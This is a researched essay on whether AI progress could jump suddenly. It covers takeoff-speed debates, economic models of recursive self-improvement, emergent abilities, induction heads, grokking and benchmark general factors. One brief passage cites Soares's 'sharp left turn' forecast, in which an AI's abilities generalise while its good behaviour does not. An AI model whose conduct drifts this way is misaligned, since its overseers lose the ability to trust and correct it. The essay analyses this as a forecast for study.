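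### The evolutionary argument for a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that intelligence is a special case, and his main precedent is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor several million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same overall structure. Yet humans build cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees have not built even primitive versions of either. Yudkowsky infers that a modest improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it achieves.

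Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). As far as the fossil record shows, evolution did not need increasing selection pressure to keep raising hominid intelligence. If so, improving a roughly human-level mind does not become drastically harder with each step, and AI researchers might pass through that level quickly.

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named a related forecast the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system will generalise well enough to master many fields, including some it was not trained for, just as humans learned rocket engineering although evolution had not selected them for it. The name refers to his further claim that the system's good behaviour would not generalise along with its abilities, just as humans invented contraception although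 evolution had selected them for leaving more descendants. The forecast bears on the pace of progress because Soares expects one underlying ability to raise performance in many fields at about the same time.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for the things at which humans excel, and that humans were not obviously much better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids were. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues similarly in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting for skill in science and engineering, so large gains in those abilities remained available until they arrived as a side effect. If evolution had selected for technological ability all along, some animals with chimpanzee-sized brains would probably have been moderately good at it. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they should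 find the intermediate stages.

It is also uncertain whether an individual human mind is so much better than an ape's. Humans can pass on what they learn through language and teaching, which lets knowledge build up over generations. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the researcher Quintin Pope argues that this explains the human takeoff. In his account, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until culture removed that limit and let people accumulate knowledge far faster than genes could change. He says AI training has no such limit left to remove, because developers already train models on the written record of human culture. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that today's models also lose most of what they learn during a task, so a method that let many copies keep and share it might have an effect like culture's.

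The argument from apes thus depends on the assumption that AI developers, like evolution, will not be aiming at the decisive ability before it appears, which fossil evidence cannot establish. This is plausible for some abilities. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for cyberattack, and if that is the whole story, a strong skill emerged as a side effect. But the company was deliberately improving code and reasoning, which are closely related to that skill, and it could watch them improve in earlier models.

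### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these questions at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find the right design, and that its system could then improve itself past everyone else's within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought intelligence depends mostly on a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many small innovations, which no single team could produce. He expected teams to trade with and copy one another, as firms do now, so that the leader would never be far ahead.

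Hanson noted that the world economy's growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and he thought another such transition could cut its doubling time from about fifteen years to weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to accelerate together. His case depends on AI progress continuing to come from many sources that cannot keep their discoveries to themselves, while Yudkowsky's depends on a few insights being worth more than all the rest. The history of technology contains examples of both patterns, so neither man could establish his premise from precedent alone.

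Christiano's objection to a jump requires less agreement about how intelligence works. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably have built one that is slightly worse. That system will already be valuable, so companies will have deployed it and the world will have begun to change. He made this precise by forecasting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this gradual scenario would mean growth of about 19% a year during the four-year doubling, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

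By a similar argument, a developer who turned one human-level system into millions overnight by copying it would cause a jump only if that system were already far better than whatever it replaced. AI Impacts compares this to releasing a new audio player. Anyone can copy the program onto every computer in the world, but each copy only replaces a slightly inferior player, so the total change is modest.

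This reasoning assumes that a slightly worse design has only slightly worse effects. A plane with nine-tenths of the range needed to cross the Atlantic was only slightly worse than one with the full range, but it was useless for the crossing. Christiano can reply that such planes were useful elsewhere, which is why people kept improving them and why the crossing surprised few who followed aviation. For general AI, his argument holds only if weaker systems are useful enough that companies build and improve them throughout. The argument would fail if the last missing part were worthless until complete, or if a developer found it where others had not thought to look.

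Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into predictions in a series of conversations that MIRI published in November 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that world output would give the warning Christiano expected, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from changing most of the economy until systems were already powerful enough to be dangerous. He could accept that a slightly worse version of such a system would exist while denying that it would have much effect. Both expected the near future to look fairly ordinary, so they had trouble finding anything to bet on.

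Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree to forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a chance of about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence from a single event. It also fits the part of Christiano's view that says a slightly worse version comes first, because a Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold the year before. Progress was still faster than he had expected.

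### How AI research could speed itself up

Runaway progress could happen without any single large discovery. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what qualifies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says that this has not happened and isn't inevitable. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, others use the term for any case where AI helps improve AI.

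The loop has four steps:

1. Researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power.
2. The developer uses the same chips as before, together with the new method, to train a more capable model.
3. The better model does more of the research, or does it better.
4. The extra research produces further improvements in method, and the loop begins again.

Whether this runs away depends on how large each round's improvement is compared with the one before. Ideas usually get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. This makes the gains smaller, while better AI researchers make them larger. The table shows invented cases in which the first round improves efficiency by 10%.

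| Next gain as a multiple of the last | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 10% | 6% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| **1.0** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **1.2** | 10% | 12% | 14.4% | 17.3% | 20.7% |

With a multiple of 0.6, the gains die away but add up to about 25%, so even a weak loop more than doubles the effect of the original discovery. With a multiple of 1.2, each gain is only somewhat larger than the last, but the process keeps accelerating as long as the multiple stays above one. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, although it could look much like one from the outside.

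Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to make the same point. As Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago added layers of uranium and graphite in 1942, each layer slightly raised the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While that average stayed below one, every burst of activity faded. At 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled about every two minutes. These gradual additions changed the pile's behaviour completely once the average passed one.

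In 2018, AI Impacts found the argument from feedback unconvincing, because feedback loops are common and very rarely dominate events. It said it could change its mind if models of the actual quantities involved implied very fast growth. Economists have since built such models, with mixed results.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three responses, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

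*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1*

They estimate the return to research by comparing growth rates. The efficiency of training methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, and estimate a response of about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

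Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives just under 0.6, close to the fading case in the table above. They also find that the return has been rising, so their estimate does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR, where two of the economists work, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

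The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and these reports vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview gives roughly 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues think such numbers are hard to interpret but clearly rising. A person can also write code several times faster without making discoveries several times faster, if the slow part is deciding what to try or waiting for an experiment to finish.

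The conclusion that the loop is too weak is just as sensitive to the pace of efficiency gains. One of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency across the whole development process improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure in the same formula raises the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The current 9% would then be enough, and the acceleration would already be under way.

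Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall later. Suppose that training a model involves two processes which each use 50 units of computing power, and that AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the improved process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help some kinds of research more than others, which would produce growth spurts of this sort. Shortages of data or chips could also slow progress. But revenue from more capable AI can buy more chips, an effect the basic calculation leaves out.

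The economists also consider an acceleration that covers only some abilities. The loop requires AI to improve only at AI research. Since much of that research has results that a program can check, progress might speed up in coding, mathematics and algorithm design while remaining slow in other work. Runaway progress in AI research could then begin without general AI, and steep gains in coding alone would not show that general AI was close.

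*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models the research process in more detail. Earlier models often treated many weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which would mean that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks.

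In his model, efficiency and capability must both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but progress has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power is spread over more tasks, so the amount of AI labour does not grow. Acceleration can sustain itself only if efficiency and the limit that human-only tasks set on research both more than double each time the total research done so far doubles. That limit is the amount of research that could get done with unlimited computing power, and it rises as AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks.

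To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. On his assumptions about how long research tasks take, each doubling removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. His estimate for capability is 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, the ratio of efficiency's continuous growth rate (about 0.92 a year) to that of research inputs (0.86).

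These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Capability passed its threshold in 85% of the draws and efficiency in 56%. Both passed in 49%, and only those draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to reflect disagreement among sources and the data are too poor to support a precise forecast.

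The most important assumption is the rate of efficiency progress, which could also reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by up to a factor of ten.

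The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest, because the loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much current AI adds to research, and find that it is too little to sustain an acceleration now. Tadepalli asks what would happen after AI had taken over most research tasks, if recent trends continued. But Tadepalli's estimate for capability assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research, and that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Real research may contain short tasks that AI still cannot do, such as recognising that a promising result is a mistake.

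Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he describes as one of the largest potential obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of released models. If testing new ideas requires large experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

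Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of their analysis suggested that the two substitute for each other easily. The other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that they hardly substitute at all. If the first result is right, AI systems that do research could keep improving AI with the chips a company already has, but if the second is right, they would soon run short. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI systems as a cheaper source of the labour.

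## Training experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

The history of other technologies is only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers can get more direct evidence by training neural networks and recording when each ability appears. In some of these experiments, an ability has appeared suddenly. The dispute over what this means began when large language models did things that smaller ones apparently could not do at all.

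### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected published scores and plotted them against the amount of arithmetic used to train each model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They counted an ability as emergent if models did no better than random guessing up to some amount of training and much better beyond it.

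Wei and colleagues plotted eight such abilities across five families of models, using prompts that included a few worked examples. One benchmark covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, where the version with 13 billion parameters did sharply better. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump only at 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and they note that better training data might lower it.

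A model's failure at one size is weak evidence that larger models of the same design will also fail. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later did better than guessing without that redesign.

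### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a point only if every token is right. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that a sum with one wrong digit then scores as badly as one with a billion wrong digits.

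The argument starts from the loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power, along curves that researchers call scaling laws. If the loss on a typical token falls smoothly, the probability *p* of getting that token right rises smoothly too.

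Now suppose that an answer has *k* tokens, or a task has *k* steps, and that each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before. The first two both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on:

*success on the whole task = p^k*

In a ten-step task, making each step 1% more likely to succeed makes the whole task about 10% more likely to succeed. The table shows larger changes.

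| Success per attempt at a step | Average steps failed out of 10 | Whole task, one attempt per step | Whole task, up to two attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 2 | 11% | 66% |
| **90%** | 1 | 35% | 90% |
| **95%** | 0.5 | 60% | 98% |
| **99%** | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99% |

If a model's success rate per step improves gradually from 80% to 99%, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 11% to 90%, because it must get every step right. The final rise is steeper for longer tasks. On a 32-step task, the length of one cyber range that the AI Security Institute uses, improving success per step from 95% to 99% raises success on the whole task from 19% to 72%.

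The formula assumes that the steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true even of tokens, and use it as an approximation. It is even less accurate for an agent that can notice a failed step and retry. With two independent attempts, the chance of passing a step is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which gives the last column of the table. The curve still has a steep part, but it occurs at lower per-attempt reliability. At 50% per attempt, two attempts give 75% per step and 6% for the whole task, so most of the increase now happens between 50% and 80%. Retries help less if the agent repeats the same misunderstanding, or if a failed attempt alerts a defender.

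Failures may also cluster in particular tasks. A model could average 80% accuracy per step because it gets every step right in four tasks out of five and fails every step of the fifth. It would then complete 80% of the tasks, although the formula gives 11%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. The largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a gap that wide can make gradual improvement look sudden.

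They then examined claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact-match scoring or a multiple-choice grade that counts only whether the right option has the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 40% to 49% still scores zero, but at 51% it gets the full point. The jumps they checked in Google's LaMDA disappeared under a score based on squared error. The 92% figure describes how researchers had scored the claimed cases, so it does not show that every jump would disappear under another score.

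Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was falling at model sizes where the scores were still close to random. But they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise. Capability has no natural scale, so neither the loss nor the score is the true measure of it.

Stanford HAI's article concluded more broadly that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", which goes well beyond arithmetic and multiple-choice tests. People can use the formula to anticipate a sudden gain only if they know the steps of a task and have measured success on each of them. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice. An intruder who completes nine of ten necessary steps has not taken over the network, so a smooth rise in reliability can suddenly change what attackers can do.

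### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some sudden changes during training happen inside the network and don't depend on which score researchers use. The best-studied example is the formation of induction heads. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, contains many attention heads, which control how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Henderson" appears in a text and "Mrs" then appears again, the head makes "Henderson" more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers, one that links each token to the token before it and another that finds the earlier match and copies what followed.

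*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short window of training, during which models become much better at using earlier text. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with this window, and small models trained on different text went through the same transition. The researchers also split the average loss into losses on single tokens and found that, after the transition, a model predicted repeated sequences better but did worse where a familiar token was followed by something new.

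*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measured induction heads directly, by subtracting the attention they gave to a wrong example from the attention they gave to the right one. This difference rose when the loss suddenly dropped. The researchers then cut the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the heads in the second layer were producing the answers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified network, the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

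In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

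A defender of Schaeffer's argument could object that probability exaggerates changes in loss. Cutting the loss on a token from 6 to 3 raises its probability only from 0.2% to 5%, while cutting it from 3 to 0.3 raises it to 74%. But Baherwani and colleagues also took the copy of the network saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved just after. This recovered most of the new ability without changing any of the earlier copy's parameters, so the obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

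The same experiments suggest why average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities improve suddenly. In an artificial task, each of 16 output bits depended on three input bits, and a small network had to learn which three. Its loss fell in sudden drops as it learned one output bit after another. When the researchers biased its attention toward the right bits from the start, the long waits before each drop disappeared. A language model learns a vast number of such patterns at different times, and averaging over them could hide the individual jumps.

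Delayed generalisation, or grokking, is another sudden change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how Power and colleagues found it in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks first fitted their training examples almost perfectly but answered new ones at random. Much later in training, they suddenly began to answer new ones perfectly. The effect depended on the variety of the examples and on weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the jumps they study, in which the training loss itself falls suddenly.

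In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one of these networks had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle. They discovered this by breaking the network's internal signals into waves of different frequencies, and they tracked the method through training by removing particular waves and measuring the effect on the loss. The method developed steadily while the network's answers to new problems were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised ones. The jump was therefore predictable in principle, but the researchers knew what to measure only after they had analysed the finished network.

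Researchers still have no agreed theory of when grokking will happen. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists several explanations, including the formation of circuits and the greater efficiency of general solutions, and describes them all as qualitative.

### Whether every training run jumps at the same size

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did hundreds of runs, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

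At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. As a result, performance jumped sharply with size for some random seeds and improved nearly linearly for others. The most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain size, even though the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. The first successes appeared suddenly, at three layers in one set of tests and two heads per layer in another, but well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

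These results count against both sides of the original dispute. The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring method did not create the split. But above a minimum size, larger networks were just more likely to learn the skill, so it is also misleading to describe the ability as switching on at a single size.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to 80 different sets of random values, then trained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero. At 10%, the scores split into one group near zero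 and another at 25% or above. Beyond 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every copy reached that level when exam questions made up just 10% of the mixture.

Losses also fell into two groups, and a statistical test found that so clear a split would occur less than 0.1% of the time if there were only one group. However, guessing among four options earns 25%, so much of the jump came from learning to answer in the required format rather than learning the subjects of the exam.

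### Whether training loss predicts test scores

If loss reliably predicted scores, developers could foresee new abilities even where scores rise steeply. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 18, or 39%, followed a simple, predictable trend. Among the other 28, some scores jumped suddenly, but forecasts could also fail because scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse as loss fell, or changed direction.

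Modest changes in method also changed the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. In the second study, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some apparent surprises may have the same cause, since a forecaster who has seen only a short stretch of a curve can easily miss where it bends.

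Forecasts might improve if they didn't rely on average loss, since two models can have the same average while differing in which tokens they predict well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier results. This could help when the average hides early signs of an ability, but it still requires a test for that ability.

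### Sudden gains from reinforcement learning

RL can use partial credit to teach a model tasks that it initially fails on every attempt. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building machines that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that a model could not have seen the solutions before. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles in one family even with 128 attempts at each.

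Training on 742 of these puzzles with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model. Giving credit for each test case that a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%. Sun and colleagues then trained the model with partial credit first and switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

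This bears on a dispute about whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues found that models without RL training often match RL-trained ones when given enough attempts, which suggests that they could already produce the solutions. The Manufactoria result is a counterexample, at least up to 128 attempts, although Sun and colleagues accept that RL mainly sharpens existing skills in easier settings. In tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, RL-trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but did badly on cases that needed a different kind of solution.

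The choice of training tasks may determine whether progress looks sudden. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives this mathematically for a simplified model of RL on checkable tasks. When the next level of difficulty is far above what a model can do, the model gets almost no reward for a long time and then rapidly masters that level. Adding intermediate tasks should therefore make progress smoother. If Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on cyberattacks, as Beren suspects, a jump between two released models could partly reflect the company's choice of training tasks.

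### From small models to frontier models

Small runs let researchers repeat and alter training in ways that would be far too expensive at the frontier. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with four million, if training data grow in proportion to model size. They found a scaling law for loss even in models that small, but only after careful tuning. The law was not visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 it was accurate, and predictions from models of up to 34 million parameters held at 268 million.

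Longer extrapolations were unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the estimate with separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged widely further out. Their method also depends on keeping the pretraining data fixed, because models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only when they are pretrained on the same data. Developers often change the data between generations of frontier models and then add RL, so loss alone poorly predicts what a new release can do.

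Small experiments can still show that learning can be sudden even when the metric is sound, and can sometimes identify the cause. They cannot show how much of a frontier model's progress happens this way. Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Finding and exploiting a software flaw, for example, draws on many skills. Small jumps in each might average out to gradual improvement, or the whole attack might become possible only when the model overcomes one last obstacle.

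The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. This jump required no further training, so a forecast based on loss would have missed it. The report says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and that it is not yet clear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

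Frontier developers could narrow this disagreement by testing the copies of a model they already save during training, both on each stage of an attack and on the whole attack, and by publishing a forecast before training ends. If success on the whole attack rose as the stage scores predicted, all-or-nothing scoring would explain the jump. If the model went from almost always failing a stage to reliably completing it between two copies, even with partial credit and enough attempts to detect rare successes, it would have learned something suddenly.

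## Correlations between tests: one general ability or several

To find out whether the abilities of large models rise together, researchers compare many models' scores on many tests. Psychologists have used the same method on people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, accounted for the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have since found this pattern in many populations, and that one component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

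### How to extract a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. Analysts start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, then take four steps:

1. Rescale each column so that every test has the same average and spread. Otherwise, a test with widely spread scores would dominate the result.
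2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the scores rise together in perfect proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises.
3. Find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first principal component.
4. Divide the variance of this component by the total variance of all the tests.

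If *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the result is simple:

*share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k*

With twelve tests and a correlation of 0.73 between them, the first component accounts for about 75% of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for about 8%.

Analysts can then look for a second component in the remaining variation, then a third, and so on. To decide how many to keep, they often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than chance would produce. Some analysts use factor analysis instead of extracting components. It separates the variation that tests share from the variation peculiar to each test, so a factor's share of the shared variation can't be compared directly with a component's share of the total.

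### Epoch AI's correlations and components

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, although its account also gives the number of benchmarks as 15. A rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests place the models, so it is less sensitive to saturation than a comparison of raw scores. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so tests of the same kind of skill were only slightly more correlated than tests of different kinds. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough.

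*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those labelled as testing the same capability correlate no more strongly than those labelled as testing different ones. This could mean that one ability dominates them all, or that the labels poorly describe what the tests require.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind Epoch's capabilities index. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and all the benchmarks listed as major contributors to it have positive weights. Graduate-level science questions, programming and competition mathematics have similar weights, so a model that scores high on this component tends to be good at all three.

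The second component is only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest mathematics problems. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. This matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

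Most models have scores for only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This makes the analysis possible, but it may also make the results look more orderly than a complete set would.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that each model has one general ability and estimates it from whichever benchmarks the model has taken. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation:

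*predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))*

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the predicted score rises as ability increases.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per point. A model with an ability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. At 170 the prediction is 88%, and at 180 it is 95%. The index thus allows for saturation, since ten more points of ability add 23 percentage points near the middle but only seven near the top.

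Two benchmarks can be compared even if no model took both. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C, their results on B help to place A and C on the same scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

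Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their equation fits fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

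Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A narrow cyber model, for example, could demonstrate an important capability without changing the index much.

### When everything improves at once

Because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, even unrelated skills can appear closely linked. Here are six invented models, two released each year, with their scores on two skills:

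| Year | Model | Skill 1 | Skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | 10 | 14 |
| **1** | B | 14 | 10 |
| **2** | C | 30 | 34 |
| **2** | D | 34 | 30 |
| **3** | E | 50 | 54 |
| **3** | F | 54 | 50 |

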